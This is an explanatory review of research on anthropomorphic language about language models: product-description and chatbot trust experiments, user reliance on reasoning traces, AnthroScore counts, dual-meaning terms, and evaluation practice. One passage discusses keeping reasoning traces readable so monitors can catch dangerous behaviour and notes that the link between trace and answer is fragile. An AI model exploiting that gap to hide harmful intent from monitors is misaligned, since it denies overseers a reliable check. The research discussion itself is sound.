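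Verbs of thinking at first seemed to be an exception. In the first of two rounds, 56.5% of the choices about personal use favoured the products described with these verbs, which were recommendation systems and personal assistants. For the second round, the researchers moved the verbs of thinking to tutoring and shopping products, and the preference disappeared (49.8%). The recommendation systems and assistants, now described with verbs of agency, still attracted 55.0%. Inie and colleagues suggest that people may like human-like wording of any kind in products like these. For drones, such wording made them less appealing in the first round but not in the second. Since the researchers made many comparisons, a few of the differences are probably due to chance.

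The participants had to choose one product from each pair without using either. Many explained that they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less damage. The experiment therefore shows that a few words in a description of under 80 words do not reliably make people prefer an unfamiliar product. It did not test whether people who have heard for years that models "reason" are more likely to accept a wrong answer from one.

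A later study by Dorsch and Deroy (2025) also found no overall effect of anthropomorphic or trust-related language on judgments of AI products, according to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The 2026 paper suggests that effects may depend on the technology, the wording and the outcome, so it tests technologies separately and measures a wider range of perceptions.

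### How the system presents itself

The way a chatbot talks could matter more than how it is described, because users see it in every reply. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. The researchers told participants they were talking to an AI system.

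The second experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied the chatbot in two ways. It had either a human emoji, a name, an informal tone and an uneven response speed, or a robot emoji and quick, neutral replies. Separately, its replies were either warm and aimed at building a relationship, or factual and focused on the task.

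On a five-point scale, people rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the least human-like one (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). They did not rate it significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. Trust did not rise everywhere, whether the researchers measured it with survey questions or a game played for real money. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that the same design could increase trust in one country and reduce it in another.

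They conclude that the effects depend on culture, which may be right. But even the effect on human-likeness was statistically significant in only three of the six countries, and they call their comparisons between countries on that measure exploratory. With several measures and many subgroups, some countries would differ by chance. The firmer result is that making a chatbot seem more human does not always make people trust it more.

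Some other studies found that trust increased. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (discussed below) cite experiments in which people trusted self-driving vehicles more when the vehicles had a name, a gender and a voice. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design, reports evidence that the pronoun "I" and emotive language make a language model's output seem more credible and less risky.

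This makes the effect of phrases such as "I'm not sure, but the shirt cost $25" hard to predict. The "I" might increase trust while the warning reduces it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that expressions of uncertainty can change how far people rely on language models, but a change in reliance is useful only if it mainly affects wrong answers. Suppose the model in the earlier example added "I'm not sure" to everything, and acceptance fell from 60% to 40%. Users would accept 6 fewer wrong answers but also 14 fewer right ones. To help users reject mainly wrong answers, the model would have to express doubt more often when it was wrong than when it was right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to represent their uncertainty, so users at that time could not assume that an answer without a warning was right.

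### Whether the user sees a trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested traces directly. They recruited high-school graduates, expecting them to know enough science to follow a trace but usually not enough to solve the problems, which were from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

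There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Other language models wrote the summaries and arguments. These are the results, including how often participants said that the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Text rated helpful |
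|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The table doesn't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, but about the same share of wrong ones. People who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and acceptance of wrong answers rose by less than four percentage points.

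Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so four points is about four judgments. Two groups with identical tendencies could easily differ by seven points. The same caution applies to showing people arguments for and against an answer, which Palod and colleagues recommend as the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With this display, acceptance of wrong answers fell by about seven points, and overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as in the group that saw traces.

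They measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% among those who saw traces. The researchers attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge. But the measure also falls when people accept more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, which is roughly what happened with the traces.

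When participants in Palod and colleagues' study called a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called a trace unhelpful, they had accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so those who had already decided that an answer was right may have rated its trace more favorably. The pattern therefore does not establish that a helpful-seeming trace leads people to accept the answer.

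The effect of the trace depended somewhat on participants' knowledge. Among those who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 58.9% with a trace and 46.7% with only the answer. Among those who said they immediately knew the answer, accuracy was higher without a trace (80.0% compared with 63.6%), but there were few such cases.

Other experiments provide better evidence that explanations can produce false trust. According to Palod and colleagues, the main result of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also watched a small number of people think aloud while using ChatGPT. In 9 of the 13 cases where ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, the person's final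 answer agreed with it.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared formats for presenting AI suggestions to tutors and to people recruited online. Written reasoning made participants significantly more likely to follow wrong suggestions, but highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect. When the AI was wrong and showed its reasoning, tutors were wrong 75.0% of the time and the online participants 79.7%. That difference was not statistically significant, but averaged over all formats, the online participants followed wrong suggestions significantly more often than the tutors.

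Explanations written for a reader may be more persuasive than raw traces, which could explain part of the difference from Palod and colleagues' results. A raw trace is long and often reverses itself, and it may contain signs of problems that a tidy explanation leaves out. This would matter in practice, because the leading companies show their customers summaries rather than raw traces. Users are also poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones.

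### Useful to a model, tiring for a reader

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found that the most useful traces for training were not easy to follow, though one might expect them to be if a trace shows how a model thinks. They trained four small models on questions about overlapping dates, using R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

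The researchers then showed each kind of text to 25 people, who read five examples and rated them on five-point scales:

| Rating | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

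Readers found R1's traces the hardest to follow and by far the most demanding. Much of this may reflect length, since the summaries had a limit of 100 words and the program's traces needed only a fact or two. A mathematician's rough notes would probably get poor ratings too and still be a record of reasoning, so the ratings don't show that R1's traces are not reasoning. The study does show that text can be good training material for a model without being a good explanation for a person, so developers who want both may need to write them separately.

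### Which mental states people attribute

Calling a model human-like could mean that it is clever or that it has feelings, and people seem to distinguish between the two. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, using a scale from 1 to 100. States connected with intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, averaged 59.4, while those connected with experience, such as happiness and fear, averaged 12.3. On a separate question about consciousness, 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating.

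Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers. When it contradicted them, they switched 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy barely changed, rising from 62.7% to 63.1%.

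People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often (regression coefficient 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46). People who attributed more experience, or feeling, to it tended to take less of its advice (coefficient −1.04). The estimate for experience is much less certain, since its interval runs from −2.04 to −0.04 and few people gave high ratings for experience. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, at least on factual questions. The association might be different for advice about a relationship.

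People's stated trust did not always match their behavior. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more general trust in it (a correlation of 0.25) but took slightly less of its advice (−0.10). *PaperTrail* (2026) found a similar gap after showing 26 people an interface that connects a model's claims to evidence. Their stated trust in the model fell moderately (by 0.44 standard deviations), but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Asking people only how much they trust a model may therefore be a poor way to measure how often they follow it.

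These ratings also depend on how the question is asked. In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious after about four minutes of conversation. Yet when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation. The two studies used different scales and sampled different countries, and some people may also have taken "conscious" to mean little more than attentive.

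Correlations cannot show that attributing intelligence to ChatGPT causes trust, because people who already trust it may rate it as more intelligent for that reason. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tried to change how intelligent an assistant seemed. It gave 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed one function or three, with or without a brief rationale. The rationale did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. People who found the assistant more human-like tended to think it more benevolent, but not reliably more able, after controlling for perceived intelligence.

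*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia et al., 2026) found that, across more than 2,000 interactions, perceived trust rose with a model's warmth, its competence and its apparent understanding of the user's point of view. Competence did not predict how human-like people found the model. So a user can trust a model for its competence without thinking of it as a person, and a study that combines all human-like traits into one score could hide this difference.

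### What months of use might change

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study spent about 20 minutes on the task. Those in Colombatto and colleagues' study answered 40 questions without learning which answers were right. This second group accepted contradictory advice 56.9% of the time in the first half and 59.6% in the second, although over a third of all the advice was wrong. People who use an assistant at work for a year, by contrast, will sometimes discover its mistakes and may suffer the consequences.

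It is hard to predict how a human-like manner would affect users. *Humanizing Machines* reports that it raises expectations, so a single failure can cause sharper anger and lower satisfaction. But Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people were slower to lose trust in human-like agents after seeing them make mistakes. Both could be true if users complain more but keep following the advice. Records of real conversations cover longer periods than these experiments, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that they show what users typed next and little of what users believed or later decided.

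## How the borrowed words shape evaluation and research

Researchers use words such as "reasoning" every day, and these words may affect which experiments they run and how they interpret the results. Counting such words in publications shows how common they are, but finding out whether they change research requires examining whether particular words affect particular research practices.

### Counting human-like sentences

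Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how well a sentence about a technical system would suit a person. Their program hides the name of the system and asks RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, what belongs in the gap. It then compares the probabilities of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", with those of non-human pronouns, such as "it":

A = ln(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

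If RoBERTa gives human pronouns a total probability of 6% and non-human pronouns 2% for the sentence "The model struggles with long sums", the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely.

The researchers applied the measure to 601,964 abstracts of papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, 55,185 abstracts in computational linguistics, and 13,719 news headlines about papers in the first collection. Average scores rose over time in both collections of abstracts, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Headlines scored higher than abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly. Most sentences about technical systems still scored far from human-like. In a random sample the researchers used to check the measure, the average score was −3.28, a score at which non-human pronouns are about 27 times as likely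 as human ones.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) extended the work to 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024. It counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above 0. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% to 40% over the two years, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers that mentioned language models.

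This kind of count can also rise because abstracts mention their systems more often. If each mention had an independent 10% chance of scoring above 0, 27% of abstracts with three mentions would be counted, compared with 41% of those with five.

Neither study shows that researchers increasingly believe that models think. The counts are good evidence of a change in style but much weaker evidence of a change in belief. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples, apparently a high-scoring one, says that language models "don't actually think". The sentence denies them a human trait, but a word for a person would still fit in place of "language models". The verb "achieve" is typical of high-scoring sentences in the first collection but of low-scoring ones in computational linguistics.

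### Terms with two meanings

A word can also mislead because specialists and other readers understand it differently. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine six terms of this kind, including these five:

| Term | Ordinary meaning | Technical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceiving something that isn't there | False or invented output |
| Reasoning | Thinking from premises to a conclusion | Writing text before the answer |
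| Introspection | Looking into one's own mind | Reporting a fact about oneself that a stronger model can't report, even with access to the first model's training data |
| Alignment | Sharing human values | Meeting narrower targets, such as a reward learned from people's preferences |
| Agent | Someone who acts on intentions and may be responsible for the result | A program that turns inputs into outputs, often in a loop with other software |

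LaCroix and colleagues coin the word "glosslighting" for using a borrowed word to suggest its ordinary meaning while keeping its technical meaning available as a defence. For example, a company can announce that its model reasons, then tell a critic it only meant that the model writes intermediate text. In their view, writers who could foresee the misunderstanding are glosslighting even if they don't intend to deceive, and quotation marks and footnotes don't remove their responsibility.

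The history of "hallucination" shows why the effects of a borrowed word should be judged separately from the intentions behind it. Researchers in text processing were already using the word in 1982 for completely wrong analyses that a program gave without any sign of trouble. In image processing, it later described invented detail that was sometimes useful. Nobody chose the word to sell chatbots, though it may now help sell them.

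The argument is conceptual, and LaCroix and colleagues didn't count how often authors retreat to the narrow meaning or test what readers understand. The experiments on product descriptions found that human-like wording had little effect on people's preferences on average. But they measured trust, and a reader could distrust a product and still overestimate what it can do.

### From a test score to a human trait

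Ibrahim and Cheng think that wording is only the visible part of the problem. They identify an assumption about human likeness at each of five stages in the development and use of language models:

| Stage | Assumption | An alternative they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best | Let models pass intermediate results on as vectors instead of words |
| Alignment | Safe models must reason about human values | Specify the behaviour required in each role and check for it |
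| Evaluation | Tests should resemble tests for people | Design tests around the weaknesses that a model's training would produce |
| Interpretation | Human-like output deserves human judgments, such as "deceptive" | Treat the output as role play and study the training that led to it |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Offer structured forms and suggested inputs |

Not every example fits well. They count splitting text into parts of words as a human-like method, and point to newer models that read raw bytes. But parts of words are larger than bytes, so the network can process the same text in fewer runs. That gave developers a good reason to use them that has nothing to do with imitating people.

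A question that measures reflection in people may not measure it in a language model. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Psychologists can use such questions to measure whether someone checks a tempting first answer, because 10 cents occurs to most people and those who reject it usually had to think. If a language model gives the correct answer, 5 cents, and researchers call it "reflective", they are applying an interpretation that depended on facts about people. The model may have checked an answer of 10 cents, or its training data may have included the problem and its solution hundreds of times.

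School examiners set only a few questions because pupils who answer those correctly can usually answer similar ones. Whether this is true of a language model has to be tested separately. In the question about Oliver's kiwis, an irrelevant remark made some models fail at sums they could otherwise do. Ibrahim and Cheng add that models' scores can depend on punctuation, dialect, and whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended.

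One recommended approach comes from McCoy and colleagues, who start from the problem a system was trained to solve and ask which errors that training would encourage. A network trained to predict text should do better when the task and the right answer are common in its training text. A researcher could test this by asking a model to carry out the same operation twice, once where the correct result is a common sentence and once where it is a rare one. Someone writing an exam for humans would have no reason to include such a pair. McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, like earlier models, did worse when the correct answer was rare, but o1 dates from 2024 and newer models may differ.

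An examination score is still an accurate record of how a model did on the examination. If a model answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly, that score may be all that someone with similar questions needs. But it is a mistake to conclude from the score that the model has whatever else a person with that score would have. An employer who wants to compare models with people can avoid this inference by testing both on the work itself.

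### From "thoughts" to readable and measurable traces

If a trace is a model's thinking, it seems natural to want to read it. Kambhampati and colleagues blame this idea for efforts to make traces look more like human working, as when DeepSeek retrained its model to stop it mixing languages. They warn that a more human-like style can also make wrong answers more convincing.

Length also seems a natural measure of thinking, and DeepSeek took longer traces as a sign of progress. Once companies were charging users for traces, other researchers trained models to write shorter ones and described this as learning to reason efficiently. Both changes could be improvements, but if researchers can interpret longer traces as more thought and shorter ones as better thought, length alone isn't evidence of either. A researcher would have to say beforehand which change to expect and why.

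Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar problem with Searchformer, a network trained on the steps of the A* search algorithm. Its developers called it "more optimal" than A* because it wrote fewer search steps for the same problem. But A* already guarantees a shortest path under standard conditions. The network may have found a better way to search, or it may have left out steps it didn't need to write to produce the path. Researchers who treat the trace as the search itself can miss the second possibility.

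The word "thoughts" also encourages researchers to look for human habits in the text. A 2026 study by Kim and colleagues used a language model to identify shifts of voice and perspective in traces, and concluded that reasoning models generate "societies of thought". Kambhampati and colleagues object that such studies don't show that the story in a trace is connected to the answer. The objection is fair, and experiments can address it. If the voices affect the answer, removing their disagreements should lower accuracy more than removing other text of the same length.

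A better reason to keep traces readable is that people can use them to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, and Korbak and colleagues have urged developers to preserve them for this purpose. Kambhampati and colleagues find this ironic, since even supporters admit that the connection between trace and answer is fragile. But a monitor can work without a complete record of what caused an action, as long as harmful actions follow recognisable text often enough. A warning in a trace could then be useful, even though the absence of one would prove little.

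### Changing the words and changing the experiments

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues called on researchers to stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. They also want researchers to stop treating a readable trace as evidence that the answer is right, and to have people or programs verify the answer instead. Developers could then train traces purely for accuracy, even if the traces no longer looked like language.

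Their position is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that a trace may contain passages that correspond to reasoning, but say this could be a coincidence that users shouldn't rely on. They exclude requests that a model sends to other software, because the software has to be able to interpret them. They also don't object to studying how traces help the model. Someone could agree with all of this and still call a particular trace reasoning if experiments showed that its steps supported one another.

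Some borrowed words can be replaced without losing meaning. For example, Cheng and colleagues recommend writing that a model's "performance is poor" instead of that it "struggles". Other replacements carry assumptions of their own. "Derivational trace", the term Kambhampati and colleagues prefer, could suggest that the text derives the answer. In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, the blogger Jessica proposes "so-called reasoning", which at least leaves open whether the model reasons, or "fake reasoning", which assumes that it doesn't.

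McDermott's remedy for wishful names also required evidence that would convince people without relying on the name. In current research, that means defining the term before the experiment and including a test condition that could show the model doesn't meet the definition. A team might decide that a model "corrects itself" only if revision fixes more answers than it makes wrong and does better than a fresh attempt of the same length. If the fresh attempts do equally well, the team can't switch to a looser definition.

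A control condition can test whether a borrowed word fits, which renaming can't do. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the traces and found that irrelevant text could help a network solve mazes, and they would have found this even if everyone had kept calling the text "thoughts". Cheng and colleagues suggest that reviewers should consider anthropomorphic wording when they assess papers, but it would probably be more useful for reviewers to ask which result would have made the authors withdraw the word.

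### What human concepts have contributed

Human comparisons have often led to methods that work. Ibrahim and Cheng credit them with helping to inspire chain-of-thought prompting and training on instructions, and want researchers to use other approaches alongside these comparisons. According to LaCroix and colleagues, psychologists' work on how animals learn from rewards influenced reinforcement learning algorithms. Those algorithms then gave neuroscientists an explanation of certain dopamine neurons, whose signals seem to represent the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got.

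The dopamine example is especially good because "learning from reward" came with a quantity that researchers could look for in both brains and programs. Without such a quantity, a method's success doesn't show that the comparison behind it was correct. Asking models to work step by step improved their answers, but Ibrahim and Cheng cite a method by Hao and colleagues in which a network feeds its last internal vector back in as input instead of writing a word. Intermediate steps may therefore help even when they aren't put into language, contrary to what the human comparison had suggested.

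Neutral language can also hide real similarities between models and people. Someone who described Claude 3.5 Haiku only as predicting a token after "Dallas" would have had little reason to look for a representation of Texas, or to replace it with one of California. The idea that the model might use an unstated premise, as a person would, suggested this experiment, which could have shown the idea to be wrong.

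Jessica quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defended such language in 1983, writing that anthropomorphism can be good when people use it to say something "that cannot as conveniently be said some other way". She also points out that nobody directly observes a person's beliefs, so declaring that only humans can have them would be arbitrary. She worries that people easily slip from speaking as if a program understood to assuming that it does. McCarthy was mostly thinking of programmers trying to predict what their software would do. A suicidal person talking to a chatbot is in a very different position and may be harmed by assuming that it understands them.

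### Two ways to get it wrong

The sixth misconception in Lin's (2026) *Six misconceptions about large language models* is that language models either "think like humans" or have "no understanding at all". According to Lin, both views confuse competence at a task with agency. Some people see a model perform well and credit it with beliefs or even rights, while others dismiss what it can do because they see no human-like agent.

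Lin finds the second error in publishers' rules for authors. In April 2026, policies from SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science stated that such systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This treats critical thinking as something a system either has completely or lacks. He would rather ask which tasks the publisher has in mind and how reliably a given system performs them. An editor could, for example, test whether a model finds planted statistical errors in manuscripts. The result might justify banning the model for that purpose, but because of its error rate rather than because it isn't human.

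Another of the six misconceptions is that language models are "just autocomplete". Lin replies that this confuses the training objective with the system people use, which may also search documents and run code. His advice to describe capabilities in terms of tasks works well for the performance sense of "reasoning". It is less helpful for the process sense, because two systems can do a task equally well even if only one of them uses intermediate conclusions.

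Capraro (2026) suggests in *LLMorphism* that people may also come to see their own minds as language models. Because a program can write like a person by predicting words, someone may conclude that people also just predict words. That doesn't follow, because similar outputs can come from different processes. For the same reason, fluent text doesn't prove that a program thinks.

Capraro fears that teachers who thought this way might accept fluent answers as understanding, and that employers might see staff as replaceable producers of text. He presents these as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. He also accepts limited comparisons, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. A commenter on Jessica's post, for instance, thought that people sometimes produce words much as chatbots do, without much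 supervision. That may well be true of small talk, and it would become the mistake Capraro describes only if the commenter extended it to all human thought.

### "The model realised its mistake"

A researcher who has just read the trace about the $20 shirt could write this sentence in at least three ways:

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The model wrote $24 and then replaced it with $25, which is correct." | A wrong answer became a right one | The complete text, a check of both figures, and confirmation that nobody gave the model a hint |
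| "The model detected that $24 was wrong and changed it for that reason." | An internal state registered the error and caused the revision | More revisions after wrong figures than after right ones, a sign of the error inside the network before the revision, and fewer revisions when researchers remove that sign |
| "The model realised that it had made a mistake." | The model grasped that its own conclusion was false, and why | The evidence for detection, a correct explanation that also guides what the model does next, and an argument that this is enough for realising something |

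The first version describes a single event. To claim that "the model corrects its mistakes", the researcher would also need to know how often revision changes right answers to wrong ones.

In the second version, removing an internal state could reduce revisions simply by damaging the model's arithmetic. The researcher should check that the model can still do the same sums, and that removing an unrelated state of similar strength has less effect on revision.

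For the third version, the researcher could add the tests for reasoning in the full sense and check whether the model withdraws other conclusions that depended on $24. Someone who thinks that realising something requires awareness would still not accept the sentence, so the researcher should say which meaning of "realised" they tested for.

The claim that a model did not detect its mistake also needs evidence. Failing to find an internal sign of the error supports that claim only if the method would probably have found one. Researchers could check this by applying the same method to cases in which a model reliably responds to errors. If the method found nothing there either, its failure to find a sign in the shirt example would be very weak evidence that the model missed its mistake.
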